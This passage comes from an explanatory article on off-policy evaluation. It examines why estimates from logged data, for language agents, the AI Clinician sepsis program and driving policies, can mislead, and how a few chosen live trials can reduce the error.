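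The last test used recordings to predict what each switch would do. If the large model took over, for example, the prediction was the result of the large model's own recorded attempt at that task. These predictions were right at least 96% of the time, but only because almost every attempt failed. In five cases, either the prediction or the real result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. It missed three real successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. (These aren't the same five cases as the changed results, although the three missed successes belong to both.)

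This is good evidence that a recording soon stops matching what a new model would do, but much weaker evidence about how often recordings give the wrong score. The models were small and solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks in their original attempts, so there were few successes to predict. Gonuguntla doesn't show that recordings would lead a developer to choose the wrong routing rule. Stronger models might often reach the same fix through different steps, in which case a recorded result could be right even though most of the recorded steps didn't match the new model's.

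### Estimators tested on language agents

The recordings in that experiment weren't weighted or corrected, so more careful estimators might do better. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared five standard estimators with its own learned world model, ADWM. Developers usually train agents in world models, but this paper uses ADWM only to test them.

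ADWM compresses each observation, such as a webpage, into a short list of numbers. It generates the list for the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. An adapter converts this list into a form the language model can read, and the agent then chooses its next action. Other parts of the system predict the reward and when the attempt ends. The estimate is the average reward over 32 simulated attempts.

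The tests covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. To get agents of different quality, Liu and colleagues took a trained agent and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran each version in the real environment, ranked the versions by performance, and compared this ranking with each estimator's. A *rank correlation* of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Five of the six comparisons used five versions of one agent, and the sixth used ten versions of two agents.

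| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The agents that produced the logs were very different from the agents under test. In household tasks with half the actions random, Liu and colleagues report that the logarithm of a trajectory's importance weight was as large as 35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The weight itself is then e³⁵, or about 1.6 million billion, so one trajectory can outweigh all the others combined.

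Plain importance sampling did worse than guessing, perhaps because of the random actions mixed into the new agent's choices. These give every permitted action some probability, including logged actions that the agent would otherwise hardly ever take. This raises the weights of the logged trajectories, so the estimate can go up as the agent gets worse.

Self-normalised importance sampling performed worse than its highest scores suggest. It scored 0.90, 0.97 and 0.90 in three comparisons, 0.13 in the one with ten versions, and zero in the two household comparisons. In long tasks, nearly all the weight can fall on a single trajectory, while other weights become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The estimate is then little more than the reward from one logged attempt, and several versions of the agent may tie. Liu and colleagues attribute the three high scores to such ties, which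 can match the true order by chance. A random order of five agents has a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order about 4% of the time.

But ADWM's own result also needs caution, because the test is easy to pass without a log. An agent usually does worse when more of its actions are random. Ranking the five versions from least to most random gives an average rank correlation above 0.9 with the published true scores, while ADWM averaged 0.82 on the same five comparisons. Liu and colleagues recognised a similar problem with fitted Q evaluation, whose usual formula automatically gives lower values to more random agents, and they changed the method to remove this advantage. The comparison with ten versions is a better test, because this rule can't rank two agents with the same share of random actions. ADWM scored 0.81 there.

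The actual estimates were far too high. These are the results for one of the household agents, averaged over five runs of ADWM:

| Share of random actions | True success rate | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

A developer who relied on these numbers would expect an agent that acts completely at random to finish more than three quarters of its tasks. The order also depended on chance, with the rank correlation varying from −0.50 to 1.00 across separate runs of ADWM on this agent.

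The estimates may be high because ADWM steers simulated observations towards ones that suit the new agent's likely next actions, whereas a real environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Liu and colleagues argue that, with a perfect model of the log, this steering produces the new agent's true distribution of trajectories, but their proof drops the division by the logging probabilities. If we apply their formula to the build log and the policy that edits half the time and reruns half the time, we get 0.9 × 0.5 for edits and 0.1 × 0.5 for reruns. These rescale to 90% and 10%, the same as the logging policy. Still, the steering seemed to help with ranking. Without it, the rank correlation for the shopping agent fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

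The test also didn't meet the conditions that the older estimators' theory assumes. The logged agents always chose their most likely output, so the log had none of the randomness that importance weights need. The recorded action also wasn't always what the agent had written. In one household task, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there, and the software replaced this invalid command with "go to cabinet 1". In such cases, the language model's probability for the recorded command isn't the probability that the whole system would take that action. Fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would take the action with the highest predicted value, because the language model didn't supply a probability for every possible action.

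These results show that standard estimators can fail badly on ordinary logs from language agents. Weighting might still work on a log with deliberate randomness and accurate probabilities. ADWM may help decide which agents to test first, but its scores can't replace a live test. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, mostly on rankings of five agents.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, it chooses one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the program's recommendations were on average reliably better than the doctors' choices.

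They trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and evaluated it on about 79,000 admissions at other hospitals, using self-normalised importance sampling. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100. The estimate was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. If we ignore a small discount for later outcomes, these estimates correspond to a fall in the death rate from about 22% to about 8%. That would be an extraordinary improvement for a condition where, as they pointed out, attempts to find new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

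A few months earlier, a group that included three of the program's developers had explained why such estimates can mislead. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy on data from one of the same databases. When a policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, importance sampling uses only patients who received the recommended treatment at every step. They counted how many of the 3,855 patients in their test data qualified:

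| Patients | Number | Average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Doctors always gave the most common treatment for the patient's state | 167 | 6 |
| Doctors always gave the learned policy's treatment | 25 | 3.7 |

The estimate for the learned policy therefore depended on about 25 patients, whose stays were unusually short. A long stay gives doctors more chances to disagree with the program. Even if doctors followed its recommendation half the time at each step, only about one patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended treatment for 13 steps in a row.

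The same problem made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors score higher on one estimator than both the doctors and the learned policy. The patients whose treatment matched this policy were those healthy enough to need neither, so most of them survived. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022) likewise warns that because doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, evaluating a policy that does so gives almost no weight to the patients who died.

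To keep more patients in the calculation, the AI Clinician's developers evaluated the program as if it would give its recommended treatment 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 treatments. Every patient then has some weight, but if doctors choose both treatments equally often, one disagreement between doctor and program reduces the patient's weight to about 1/2,400 of what it would have been with an agreement, and a patient with two or three disagreements hardly affects the result.

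They had also found that patients whose doses were closest to the program's recommendations were the least likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most of the dose levels were small compared with the largest doses, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose usually meant that the patient had received a lot of the drug. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

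In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the AI Clinician's method against another group's published critique. They pointed out that the program recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it wasn't simply benefiting from healthy, untreated patients. They had also removed rare treatments from its options. In 513 of its 750 patient states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. Removing rare treatments helps ensure that the logs contain examples of the recommended treatment at each step, but it doesn't provide many patients whose treatment matched the recommendations over a whole stay.

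Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of patients was accurate. When it simulated the doctors' policy, it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the true rate was 22.5%. This check is useful, but it can't confirm what would happen under the program's policy, because the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments. The researchers agreed that off-policy evaluation was very difficult and said the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

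Later medical studies have had the same shortage of matching patients. In 2024, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated a policy for giving a sedative. The effective sample size was 3 out of 2,531 patients in the original group and 8 out of 274 in a second group. The researchers considered both too small for a reliable evaluation. Much larger logs don't necessarily solve this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to study drugs that prevent blood clots. In one evaluation, the effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was nearly a million billion.

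*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often a new sepsis policy agrees with doctors, among other measures, because researchers couldn't test the policy on living patients. Agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate and perhaps less risky, but a policy that copied all of the doctors' mistakes would agree with them perfectly. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that these systems still need prospective studies, which follow new patients, before doctors use them to guide treatment. The AI Clinician's estimated benefit is therefore best understood as a reason to run a careful trial rather than a prediction of how many lives it would save.

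### Recorded drives and simulated ones

A recorded drive has the same limit as a recorded coding attempt. If a new driving program brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recording still shows the road from a car that hadn't braked yet. Researchers can put the recorded roads and traffic into a simulator, where the program's actions change the car's position, and compare how the program drives there with an estimate from the recordings alone.

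Li and colleagues made this comparison in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose recordings each cover about nine seconds of traffic. The logging policy was the human driver, and the target policy was a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program lost points whenever it left the road or overlapped another object. They found its true average score by running it in the simulator once on each test recording.

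Estimates from recordings alone were inaccurate, and adding more recordings hardly helped. The typical error fell from 0.0403 points with 500 recorded drives to 0.0383 with 1,000 and 0.0377 with 2,000. The extra recordings mostly showed more human driving. Per-decision weighting and the doubly robust method were too unstable for a useful comparison.

This evidence comes from a simulator, and the program might do better or worse on a real road. It also covers one program over a few seconds of driving, so it doesn't show whether tests on recordings would rank several programs correctly.

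### Choosing a few live trials

If more recordings don't help, a few live trials, or *probes*, may do so. Li and colleagues choose these trials by minimising the *mismatch* between the data and the target policy:

Ψ = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a).

Ψ is the average squared weight again, where d(s,a) is the target policy's visit frequency and q(s,a) is the frequency in the log and the trials together. Its smallest possible value is 1, when the data match the target policy exactly. For a fixed amount of data, reducing Ψ reduces the limit on the expected squared error.

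In the build example, suppose the company can afford 50 live trials to evaluate the policy that edits 80% of the time and deletes the lock file 20% of the time. From the log alone, Ψ is infinite, because the log contains no deletions. The company could use the 50 trials in several ways:

| How the company uses the trials | Deletions it observes | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the new policy | 10 | 4.9 |
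| Choose among the three actions at random | about 17 | 3.3 |
| Always delete | 50 | 1.6 |

Using all 50 trials for deletions lowers the limit on the squared error to about a third of what it would be if the trials followed the new policy. Following the policy would use 40 of the trials for edits, and the log already has 900 edits.

Longer tasks are more complicated because a trial has to reach a state before it can test an action there. For example, to test a deletion after a failed edit, the agent must first make an edit that fails. The method therefore considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. The visits to each state must equal the number of trials that start there plus the number that arrive from other states, with later steps counting for less. In each state, the trial policy then chooses actions in proportion to their planned visits in the best pattern.

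To calculate this pattern, the evaluator needs to know where the target policy would go, but the log has the least information about places it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues therefore run the trials in three equal rounds. They first estimate the target policy's visits from the log, then use each round's results to improve the estimate before choosing the next trials, though a poor first estimate can still waste some of them.

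On a small grid where an agent had to walk around a wall, the target policy's true score was 3.0, and estimates from 100 logged trajectories were typically off by about 3.0. Five trials that followed the target policy reduced the error to about 0.9, while five chosen by the new method reduced it to about 0.3.

The driving results below show the typical error in hundredths of a point. Actions in the "random" trials mostly followed the human driver but were sometimes random.

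| Recorded drives | Trials | Recordings only | With random trials | With trials of the new program | With chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 recordings, 50 chosen trials reduced the error by 70%. The advantage over simply running the new program was large with few trials and almost disappeared with 200. With 500 recordings and 100 trials, running the new program did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who can run many trials may not need a method for choosing them.

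The trials can still be dangerous. The method selects actions with little data, and in a hospital there may be little data on a treatment because doctors know it is harmful. In the driving study, all the trials took place in the simulator, so crashes hurt no one.

Software agents can work in copies of a project, so an evaluator can use Gonuguntla's method of rerunning recorded commands to start a trial at a chosen step. Calculating where the trials would help most is harder. Li and colleagues described each driving situation with 12 measurements, then sorted the situations into 40 groups and the actions into 25. A coding agent's long text histories would be much harder to group.
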